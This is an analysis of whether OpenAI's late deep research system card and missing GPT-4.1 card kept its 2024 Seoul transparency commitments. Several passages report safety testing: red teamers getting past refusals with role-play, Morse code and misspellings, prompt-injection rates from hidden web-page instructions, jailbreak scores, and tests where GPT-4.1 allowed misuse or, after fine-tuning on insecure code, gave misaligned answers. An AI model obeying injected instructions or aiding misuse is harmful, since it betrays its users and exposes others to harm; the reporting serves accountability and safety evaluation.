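# OpenAI's Seoul transparency pledge and its late and missing system cards of 2025

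## What OpenAI promised about public transparency

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was one of sixteen AI developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Their promises included being open with the public about how they assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models. OpenAI usually does this through system cards, which are reports on an AI system's safety tests, limits and safeguards. In February 2025 the company launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks before publishing its system card. In April 2025 it released the model GPT-4.1 without a system card. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies' promises, later graded OpenAI's compliance and filed a complaint. Whether either release broke a promise depends a good deal on the wording of the commitments and of what OpenAI told governments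 about its system cards.

### The Seoul summit and commitments I to VI

The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed the first AI Safety Summit, held by Britain at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first signers of the commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. In the same release, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, endorsed the commitments and singled out their "emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them, but added that a voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory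 measures".

The full text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments, all of them voluntary. In the first six, the companies undertake to:

- I: assess the risks of their frontier models and systems across the lifecycle, including before deployment;
- II: set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them;
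- III: explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds;
- IV: set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all;
- V: keep investing in their ability to do all of this;
- VI: keep to commitments I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources.

Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France. A safety framework is a policy for measuring severe risks and deciding when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI already had one, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023.

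### Commitment VII, clause by clause

In Commitment VII, the signers promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)". Publishing a safety framework is not enough to keep this promise, because a framework is a plan and the promise covers its implementation. Commitments I and II require a company to assess each frontier model before deployment and check it against the thresholds. Most naturally read, Commitment VII therefore requires the company to tell the public the results of those checks for each model.

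Commitment VII can also be read more weakly. It appears under Outcome 3, a heading about companies' "approaches to frontier AI safety" being "appropriately transparent", so a company could argue that a good general account of its procedures is enough. The drafters did not rule this out, though it fits poorly with the word "implementation".

The pledge allows two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, as a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack clearly would. It may also withhold details that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Commercial sensitivity alone is therefore not enough, but the company itself decides whether it outweighs the public's interest in knowing. Both exceptions concern what a company publishes, not when, so they do not easily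 justify releasing a full report some weeks after launch, unless something in it was too sensitive to publish at launch and stopped being so soon afterwards.

The last clause deals with whatever the public does not get to see. Companies "should still share" more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". For OpenAI the home government is that of the United States. (Commitment VIII, the only other one under Outcome 3, is a promise to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing a company's risks and its adherence to its framework.)

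Commitment VII names no document, so a company can keep it with a system card, a blog post or something else. The Seoul text sets only one deadline, for the safety framework, and makes nobody responsible for enforcement. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department about mandatory rules, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) count the Seoul text among voluntary measures that carry no penalties and often have no monitoring. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told TechCrunch (2025) that each company decides "whether or when" to release a system card.

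### Two promises in the preamble

Anyone looking only at Commitment VII would miss two passages in the preamble that bear more directly on system cards.

In one, the companies affirm their commitment to a list of current best practices, including publicly reporting a model or system's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. This comes much closer than anything in Commitment VII to describing a document about a particular model.

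In the other, the companies accept that their approaches to all three outcomes, including transparency, may evolve as the science does. If their approaches change, they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

The list of best practices closely follows eight voluntary commitments that OpenAI and six other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. In the sixth, recorded in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to publish reports on all significant new public model releases within scope, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. Only models more powerful overall than any then on the market were in scope. Fist (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that this excluded any new model only as capable as GPT-4.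 Wang and colleagues note that in September 2023 the White House reworded the test to compare a new model with the same company's best existing one.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI an overall score of 83% on these eight earlier promises, the highest of sixteen companies, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average was 53%.

### Which models the promises cover

A footnote limits the Seoul text to frontier AI. The UK and Republic of Korea governments define this as highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The wording derives from the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023), written for the Bletchley summit.

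A model falls under this definition if it only matches the best in the world, which makes the Seoul scope wider than that of the original White House commitments. The definition also covers systems, so a new product built around an existing model can qualify. But it includes no benchmark, amount of computing power or list for deciding whether a model matches the best. A model that is excellent at programming and ordinary elsewhere, or a cheaper relative of a company's flagship, might or might not qualify, and the company that releases it makes the first judgment.

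In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI uses later definitions from California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act, which rely on thresholds of computing power. Those definitions did not apply to the promises made in 2024.

### What a system card contains

OpenAI explained the idea in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), addressed to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency within the US Commerce Department. It argued that a card should usually describe the whole system, not only the model inside it, because the effects depend on how people use the system and on safeguards such as access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI also thought it "reasonable for external stakeholders to expect information on these topics", and it saw a benefit for itself because preparing a card helps shape its internal practices.

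OpenAI's system cards describe how a model was trained and include its scores on safety tests and the results of evaluations for severe risks. In the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, had reviewed the test results and concluded that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Commitments I and II generate this kind of information. The card for a later model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, includes tests of how the model handles difficult requests for forbidden content, along with earlier models' scores.

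OpenAI has described system cards as documents published at launch. When it opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of safety test scores, in May 2025, it contrasted the hub's periodic updates with system cards, which "share safety metrics at launch", according to the announcement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. The company still publishes cards, and in the autumn of 2026 its *Deployment safety* page carried several for the GPT-6 family, including short addenda for updated versions.

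### What OpenAI told governments, 2023 to 2025

In its NTIA comment of 12 June 2023, the earliest relevant statement, OpenAI called publishing system cards "a key part of our approach to accountability". OpenAI (2023) repeated that sentence in its 26 October 2023 update for the UK summit, while describing how it was carrying out the White House commitments. As examples, it said it had published system cards for the image generator DALL-E 3 and for GPT-4's vision capabilities before making each available in ChatGPT.

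On the day of the Seoul summit, OpenAI (2024) welcomed the new commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken" and listed ten safety practices, which did not include system cards. OpenAI had launched a new flagship model, GPT-4o, eight days earlier but did not publish its system card until August.

OpenAI discussed system cards again in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published on 7 February 2025, ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit. The company listed the cards it had released since signing the voluntary commitments and promised to publish one for deep research before widening access to the tool.

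OpenAI also made a statement to the OECD, which runs a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers under a G7 code of conduct. The OECD does not check what companies submit. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, one day after the release of GPT-4.1. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the OECD (2025) had asked companies for their first reports by then.

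| Date | Statement | Releases for which OpenAI said it publishes system cards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | OpenAI to the NTIA | "new AI systems that we deploy" |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI, for the UK summit | "new AI systems that we deploy" |
| 21 May 2024 | OpenAI, on the day of the Seoul summit | System cards not mentioned |
| 7 February 2025 | OpenAI, for the Paris summit | "new frontier AI systems" |
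| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI to the OECD | "Typically", significant releases that "advance the frontier of capabilities" or bring "novel net-new risks" |

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI narrowed its promise from all new releases to new frontier releases and dropped the phrase about accountability. The 2023 wording plainly called for a system card for GPT-4.1, but OpenAI could argue that the 2025 wording did not.

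The 2023 sentence described what OpenAI did, in the present tense, and was not strictly a pledge. It was also never quite accurate. The list of cards in OpenAI's report to the OECD omits GPT-4 Turbo, which the company released in preview less than two weeks after the October 2023 update. So the new wording may have brought the description closer to the practice. Still, OpenAI chose to give the broad version to two governments, in documents meant to show that it was accountable, and readers were entitled to rely on it.

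OpenAI did not mention the change in the Paris update or the OECD report, and no separate announcement of it has come to light. This may breach the preamble's promise to explain changes through public updates. OpenAI has a decent defense for the move from "new AI systems" to "new frontier AI systems", because the broad wording predates Seoul and the Seoul commitments only ever covered frontier AI.

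The OECD wording is harder to defend. By February 2025 OpenAI was presenting system cards to governments as progress on its Bletchley and Seoul commitments, which made the cards part of its approach to transparency under Outcome 3. Two months later it described a practice under which a model would typically get no card if it matched the frontier without advancing it and brought no new kind of risk. But the Seoul definition covers such a model. In the same answer OpenAI also wrote that it publishes cards for "our frontier models and other significant launches", and it is unclear which sentence described the rule it followed. If it followed the narrower one, it owed the public an explanation.

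## Deep research: a system card 23 days after launch

Deep research needed a system card under even the narrowest of these descriptions, and OpenAI promised one the day after launch. Critics objected to the timing.

Deep research is an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The user describes what they want to know, and the system spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web, reading pages and PDFs, following up what it finds and writing a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it ran on a version of o3, a reasoning model the company had not yet released. For some weeks it was the public's only way to use the full-sized o3, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional pointed out in *Knowledge Navigator*.

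OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, compared with 9.1% for the company's earlier reasoning model o1. Deep research could browse the web and run code during the test, so the comparison favors it. Even so, it almost certainly counted as frontier AI under the Seoul pledge.

### From the Pro launch to the card

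OpenAI's own pages give this sequence for February 2025:

- **2 February:** OpenAI launches deep research for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month and get up to 100 queries. It expects to reach Plus subscribers in about a month if safety checks go well.
- **3 February:** It adds a note to the launch page giving the underlying model an overall risk rating of Medium and promising a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".
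- **5 February:** It admits Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.
- **7 February:** In its update for the Paris summit, it promises a card "before we expand access".
- **25 February:** It publishes the card and admits Plus subscribers.

A copy of OpenAI's launch page printed on 21 February already has the notes of 3 and 5 February, so OpenAI did not add them in hindsight. Engadget's *OpenAI expands Deep Research to all paying ChatGPT users* confirms that the wider release also covered the Team, Edu and Enterprise plans.

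Pro subscribers in Britain, Switzerland and the EEA therefore had deep research 20 days before the card appeared. This broke neither of OpenAI's promises, because the one of 3 February concerned Plus subscribers and the one of 7 February came two days after these Pro subscribers gained access. But the Paris wording was imprecise. OpenAI had just expanded access to 32 more countries without a card, and an official reading the update in Paris could hardly have guessed that "expand access" meant only adding deep research to cheaper subscriptions.

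OpenAI only just kept the promise. It published the 35-page card on the day Plus subscribers got access, which left them no time to read it beforehand.

### What the public could not read

For most of February, the public had only one safety result, the overall rating of Medium. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), then in force, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories of severe risk, and could deploy only those rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. Anyone who knew this rule could infer from the launch that the rating was Low or Medium.

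OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gave a Medium rating in each of the four categories, with the evidence behind it.

| Category | What Medium meant | A main result for deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Meaningful help for existing experts in creating a known threat | Up to 72% on questions about obscure laboratory know-how, against an expert consensus score of 80% |
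| Cybersecurity | Much faster work on key attack tasks, for example in less than half the time | 47% of professional-level hacking challenges solved without web access, 70% with it |
| Persuasion | Content about as persuasive as typical human writing | More persuasive than a random human reply roughly 80–90% of the time |
| Model autonomy | Completing varied chains of actions and acquiring resources, or doing well-specified coding tasks | 68% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test solved, about 20 points above o1 |

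Deep research was the first model OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. The hacking scores are based on up to 12 attempts at each challenge, and the higher score should be read with caution because the model had web access and often found published solutions. On single attempts at professional-level challenges, the success rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7% once OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found hints or answers. With those runs removed, browsing made no clear difference across the challenges. OpenAI added that such contests are much simpler than real attacks, and concluded that the release posed no significant risk to the general public. Outside specialists could not assess that reasoning before 25 February.

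OpenAI gave a more serious warning about biology, writing that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model that could give such help would have been rated High, and OpenAI could not have released it without further safeguards. OpenAI expected models to reach this level in the near future and urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials. In *Deep research System Card*, a blog post published the same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the passage "slightly unsettling".

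Deep research seems to have been some way below the High risk level. It scored 28% on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, while the median expert scored 42%. The released version also refused to complete the most sensitive biological tasks. Biosecurity experts from Signature Science used a version without safety training to try to design new threats. They found it clearly better than o1 at connecting scattered knowledge, but none of the 31 scenarios they examined reached a High or Critical level.

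OpenAI also brought in more than 30 outside red teamers, testers who try to make a system misbehave. They got past some of deep research's refusals with role-play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. One used it to find the communication channels of a group with a record of promoting violence. On a standard set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat safeguards, deep research avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time. That was better than GPT-4o's 89% but worse than the 99% for o1, which OpenAI already sold.

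Two sets of tests dealt with risks that come from reading the web:

- **Prompt injection.** An attacker hides instructions in a web page in the hope that the model will obey them. In text-only tests, five types of attack succeeded between 1.5% and 4.0% of the time before OpenAI added its protections, and at most 0.5% afterwards. In tests that included images, the range before protection was 5.4% to 18.5%. Afterwards only one type still worked, once in 38 tries. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than these.
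- **Privacy.** Deep research can assemble scattered facts about a private person into a profile. On 55 handwritten test prompts, the protected system followed OpenAI's personal data rules 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a version without guardrails. On 200 machine-written prompts the figures were 98% and 78%.

These numbers are mostly reassuring, and they would have been useful to Pro subscribers. Before giving deep research a confidential file, a subscriber would want to know how often a malicious web page can take control of the tool.

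### OpenAI's case for a staged release

OpenAI wrote on the card's web page that it had carried out safety testing, Preparedness Framework evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch. It said it had also run extra tests on web browsing and added new safeguards, then used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks".

This is plausible, and nothing published since contradicts it. The framework required testing before the Pro launch, because a footnote defines deployment to include any release with an effect outside the company. But in the framework, OpenAI promised to share reports and decisions only with its board and staff, and set no date for telling the public. The card does not separate the results OpenAI had on 2 February from those it obtained later, so outsiders still cannot tell how much the company knew at launch.

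A staged release limits exposure. Far fewer people pay $200 a month than $20, each subscriber had a monthly usage cap, and OpenAI could monitor how they used the system. It offered deep research only in ChatGPT, not through its API, the interface that lets developers build a model into their own software and run it at scale. These limits matter a good deal for persuasion. OpenAI noted in the card that a slow, expensive system with low usage limits is a poor tool for mass influence campaigns.

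They matter less for biology and hacking, where the worry is a few capable people for whom $200 is little obstacle. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) made a similar point in *We're in Deep Research*, soon after the launch, noting that anyone could pay and open several accounts to get more queries. He thought the system was probably safe but asked how anyone outside OpenAI would know. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom he quotes, saw value in releasing a system in stages but objected that this "doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'".

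Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI for its position. By his account, the company thought it had to share safety information once it offered a new model to Plus or free users or through the API, but not when it offered one only to Pro subscribers. This rule does not appear in the Seoul text, which defines frontier AI by what a system can do, not by subscription price. A few weeks earlier, in January 2025, OpenAI had published a card for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks, even though it was still available only to Pro subscribers.

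The need for more testing is a better excuse, but it justifies only an incomplete card at launch. On 2 February, OpenAI could have published the results it had used to decide to launch, then added the rest on 25 February.

### How the delay compares with other launches

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its *ChatGPT release notes* and the Paris update. The Paris update gives only the month for OpenAI's earlier system cards.

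| System | Launch | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | August 2024 | About three months |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | December 2024 | Same month |
| Operator | January 2025 | January 2025 | Same month |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | None |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None |

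The delay for GPT-4o was much longer, and it affected many more people because OpenAI gave the model to free users from the start. Most of the wait came after OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments. One partial explanation is that OpenAI released only the text and image features in May, while the advanced voice mode, which carried its own risks, reached Plus subscribers in September.

By early 2025 OpenAI was able to publish a system card on launch day. It did so for o3-mini, two days before it released deep research, and for GPT-4.5, two days after it published the deep research card. (GPT-4.5 also went first to Pro subscribers in ChatGPT, but OpenAI released it to developers through the API as well, so OpenAI's own rule required a card.) Deep research was the exception that winter, and it was more capable than o3-mini, which came out the same weekend.

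### A late card and a pledge without a deadline

Commitment VII sets no deadline, so read literally it allows a late card. On 25 February OpenAI published a detailed and partly unflattering account of its tests. Mowshowitz himself called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments, which is a weaker charge than saying OpenAI had broken them.

The literal reading allows any publication date, though, so a company can never break the commitment as long as it still intends to publish something. When a contract sets no time for performance, courts usually require it within a reasonable time. The Seoul commitments are not a contract, but the same approach makes sense. What counts as reasonable depends on the purpose of the information and how hard it is to produce. The purpose is to let users, researchers and governments judge a system's risks while they can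 still act on them. Commitment I requires companies to assess risks before deployment, so the main results should already exist at launch, leaving only the writing and checking.

By that standard the deep research card was late. Pro subscribers used the system for three weeks with only a one-word risk rating, Medium, and OpenAI has given no good reason for withholding the results it already had. Still, it is hard to call this a breach of Commitment VII. The audience was limited, and OpenAI said within a day that a card was coming, tied its release to a definite event, and kept to that schedule. The three-month wait for GPT-4o's card is much harder to defend as reasonable, because that model was open to everyone. This defense also depends on a card eventually appearing, and OpenAI did not publish one for GPT-4.1.

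## GPT-4.1: a release without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller and cheaper versions, mini and nano. Its launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, includes dozens of benchmark scores and praise from business customers, but no safety results. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate system card.

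OpenAI was still publishing system cards for other models. It released a revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April, and a day later it launched the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card, the first under the new framework.

At first OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 only through its API, as Willison noted in *GPT-4.1* (2025). On 14 May it added the model to ChatGPT for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users. VentureBeat reported that Michelle Pokrass, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company had planned to keep GPT-4.1 for developers but changed course when ChatGPT users asked for it. OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub the same day with safety scores for GPT-4.1, a month after developers had started building on the model.

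### Testing the explanation against the Seoul definition

The Seoul definition covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. GPT-4.1 was clearly general-purpose, since it could write software, analyze legal documents and interpret images. It is less clear whether it matched the most advanced models. In the launch post, OpenAI compared it with several of the company's earlier models, running o1 and o3-mini at their high settings.

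| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (programming exercises in several languages) | 52.9% | 18.2% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
| MultiChallenge (following instructions through a conversation) | 38.3% | 27.8% | 43.8% | 44.9% | 39.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
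| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on every test here and had the highest score of the four models on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI left out 23 of that test's 500 problems because they would not run on its systems, but GPT-4.1 would still score 52.1% if they all counted as failures. Its rank in coding depends on the test, since it trailed both reasoning models on the Aider exercises. It was also well behind them in mathematics and science.

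GPT-4.1 could also take in more text at once: about a million tokens, or pieces of words, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported a record score of 72.0% for GPT-4.1 on questions about long videos without subtitles.

OpenAI's choice of comparison models makes GPT-4.1 look somewhat stronger than it was. Deep research, on sale since February, had scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because o1 scored roughly seven points higher in the deep research card than in the GPT-4.1 post, but that difference is smaller than deep research's lead over GPT-4.1. The Seoul definition also refers to the most advanced models from any company, and OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 only with its own. Willison pointed out that Google's Gemini models had led on long inputs for a year, so GPT-4.1 was catching up in this respect, which is enough under a definition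 that says "match or exceed".

"The capabilities present in the most advanced models" more naturally means their general level, and GPT-4.1 was below that level, since it scored 48% in mathematics when o3-mini scored 87%. If one outstanding capability were enough to make a model frontier, GPT-4.1 would qualify on long inputs and video, but so would a great many other models that are excellent at one thing.

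Another approach is to count only the capabilities that bear on severe harm, which is the concern of the Seoul commitments. GPT-4.1 trailed in scientific knowledge, which matters for biological weapons. It was strong in software engineering, which matters for hacking and for automating AI research, though it was weaker than deep research, which OpenAI had rated Medium for cybersecurity. On balance, OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" is defensible under the Seoul text, but the case was less clear-cut than that phrase suggests.

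It was also hard to reconcile with how OpenAI marketed the model. The company called GPT-4.1 "a leading model for coding" and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July, because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at a much lower price. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice to switch therefore moved from a model with a system card to one without.

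### What the revised framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A new or updated release falls under the framework if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. OpenAI gives four examples:

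- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3;
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant ones used only internally;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data), if it makes the earlier assessment out of date;
- an incremental update or distilled model (a smaller one trained from a larger one) that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

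The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. OpenAI does not define "frontier model" in the document.

The disclosure rules are better than those of 2023, when OpenAI did not commit to publishing any reports. It has now committed to publishing results for "major deployments", including the scope of testing, the evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model. It may shorten or redact this material to protect safety or intellectual property.

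But OpenAI did not define "major" or set a deadline for publication. Putting GPT-4.1 and its mini version into ChatGPT was a major deployment by number of users, but it may not have been one by added danger. OpenAI also did not promise to tell the public when it decides that a model falls outside the framework, so outsiders do not know whether the Safety Advisory Group ever considered GPT-4.1. Strictly, the new rules did not apply to the model because it came out a day too early.

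### Adler's objection and the case for minimum practices

Steven Adler, quoted earlier, is a former OpenAI safety researcher. Nolan reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025) that Adler had called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble". Adler pointed out that system cards are voluntary, so OpenAI was free to publish nothing about GPT-4.1, even though it had told governments that the cards were central to its accountability. Officials deciding whether to regulate will consider what companies already do without being required to, so a company that lets such a practice lapse has given them a false picture.

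Adler also said that OpenAI had dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models from its revised Preparedness Framework. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, and he thought removing a promise was better than keeping it and ignoring it. But he wanted OpenAI "to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment", according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The same objection applies to OpenAI's quiet narrowing of its statements on system cards.

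Adler wants every leading developer to follow a set of minimum practices. On 16 April 2025, two days after the GPT-4.1 launch, he proposed a minimum testing period in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, so that a careful company would not fall behind a hasty one. Two weeks later he challenged the idea of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the safest. He argued that competition makes developers fix faults that customers notice, but cannot get every developer to adopt safe enough practices. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. Adler's group Guidelight proposed a transparency standard in May 2026.

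Later evidence supports him on this point. In December 2025, 19 months after the Seoul summit, only twelve companies had published safety frameworks, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then twenty had promised to. (METR is a research group that evaluates AI models.)

The main argument against fixed minimums is that if every release required a report as long as the one for deep research, safety staff would have less time for the models most likely to be dangerous. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed evaluations that could keep up. Limited staff time is a fair reason to make some reports short, but a weak reason to publish none, because a company that has tested a model already has the results.

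### OpenAI's reply

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered the criticism on X when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT. He argued that the model introduced no new kinds of input or output, added no new ways of interacting with it, and was not more intelligent than o3, so the safety considerations were substantial but different from those for a frontier model.

The comparison with o3 is a good argument about severe harm, since o3 had stayed below the High threshold and a weaker model probably would too. On 14 April, before the o3 card appeared, the deep research card already offered similar reassurance. OpenAI could have explained this in a paragraph at launch.

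But a model's intelligence is a poor guide to more ordinary failings. A less capable model can be easier to trick, or worse at following the rules a business sets for its chatbot. GPT-4.1 brought no new modality, but it could read eight times as much text at once as GPT-4o, and customers might reasonably ask whether it would still refuse harmful requests in inputs that long. OpenAI had not previously treated a lack of new danger as a reason to skip a card. It published the *GPT-4.5 system card* even though the card reported no "significant increase in safety risk compared to existing models".

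An OpenAI spokesperson gave CyberScoop a different answer, pointing to the scope of the new framework and to a 2023 post in which the company focused only on models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That limit comes from the White House commitments, the narrower of the company's two promises.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the rule OpenAI had reportedly given Zvi Mowshowitz in February. Under that rule, releasing GPT-4.1 through the API would have been enough to require safety information.

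### The scores on the Safety Evaluations Hub

VentureBeat and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported the hub's main results for GPT-4.1. The best possible score for each is 1.

| Test | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard disallowed requests | 0.99 | Avoiding unsafe answers |
| Harder disallowed requests | 0.86 | The same, on more difficult prompts |
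| Human-sourced jailbreaks | 0.96 | Resisting prompts collected from human red teamers |
| StrongReject | 0.23 | Resisting the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques for each prompt |
| System and user conflicts | 0.71 | Obeying the higher-priority system instructions when a user contradicts them |
| SimpleQA | 0.40 | Accuracy on short factual questions, without web access |
| PersonQA | 0.63 | Accuracy on questions about people, without web access |

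The test counts only the jailbreak techniques that work best against each prompt, so the 0.23 does not mean that 77% of all jailbreaks work. It is still a poor result, and VentureBeat noted that o3 and even the small GPT-4o mini did better. The 0.71 also matters to businesses, because they rely on system instructions to keep a chatbot to its job.

Without a card, reporters had to interpret these numbers for themselves. eWeek described StrongReject as a test of "advanced, research-level attempts" to get around safeguards, and VentureBeat suggested that security staff might value the model's resistance to common jailbreaks. But OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) describes StrongReject as a test of resistance to "common attacks from the literature". A customer who relied on the press coverage could have concluded that only specialists needed to worry about the low score.

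OpenAI presented the hub as a supplement to system cards and advised readers to consider its scores alongside those cards and the company's Preparedness assessments, but GPT-4.1 had no card. The hub covers a subset of OpenAI's text-based tests. Its four groups of tests deal with forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions, and none measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The hub also lacks the account of training, the findings of outside testers and the reasons for release that a card can provide. Its one advantage over a card is that OpenAI updates it periodically.

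### What outside testers found

Others provided some of the missing safety information. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, set up a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. According to CyberScoop, it concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

SplxAI had used instructions written for GPT-4o, so it was mainly testing what happens when a business replaces that model with GPT-4.1. Adding OpenAI's prompting advice to the old instructions did not help, and sometimes made the results worse. A new set worked better but took four to five hours to write. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the testers, expected many businesses to upgrade because OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o. OpenAI had warned in its launch post that the model could be more literal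 and needed explicit prompts, but it presented this as a tip for getting better results and did not mention security.

Researchers led by Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and found that it gave misaligned answers, for instance about gender roles, more often than GPT-4o, according to AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*. Ordinary users would not encounter this fine-tuned version, so the finding mainly concerns developers who customize models.

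In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in simulated scenarios. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. GPT-4o and o4-mini had system cards, so a card alone would not have made GPT-4.1 behave better, but customers could have learned from one at launch what to guard against.

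### Would such a release need a report in 2026?

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing safety information, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, does. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including OpenAI, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

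The California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold avoids arguments over whether a model matches the best in the world, but outsiders can seldom check how many operations a model took. OpenAI has not disclosed the number for GPT-4.1. It described GPT-4.5 as "large" and "compute-intensive" and GPT-4.1 as much cheaper to use, which suggests that GPT-4.1 is smaller but doesn't prove that it took less computing power to train. A similar model could well fall below the threshold and need no report, however many people used it.

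The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so EU rules are more likely to cover such a release. But the detailed report they require goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

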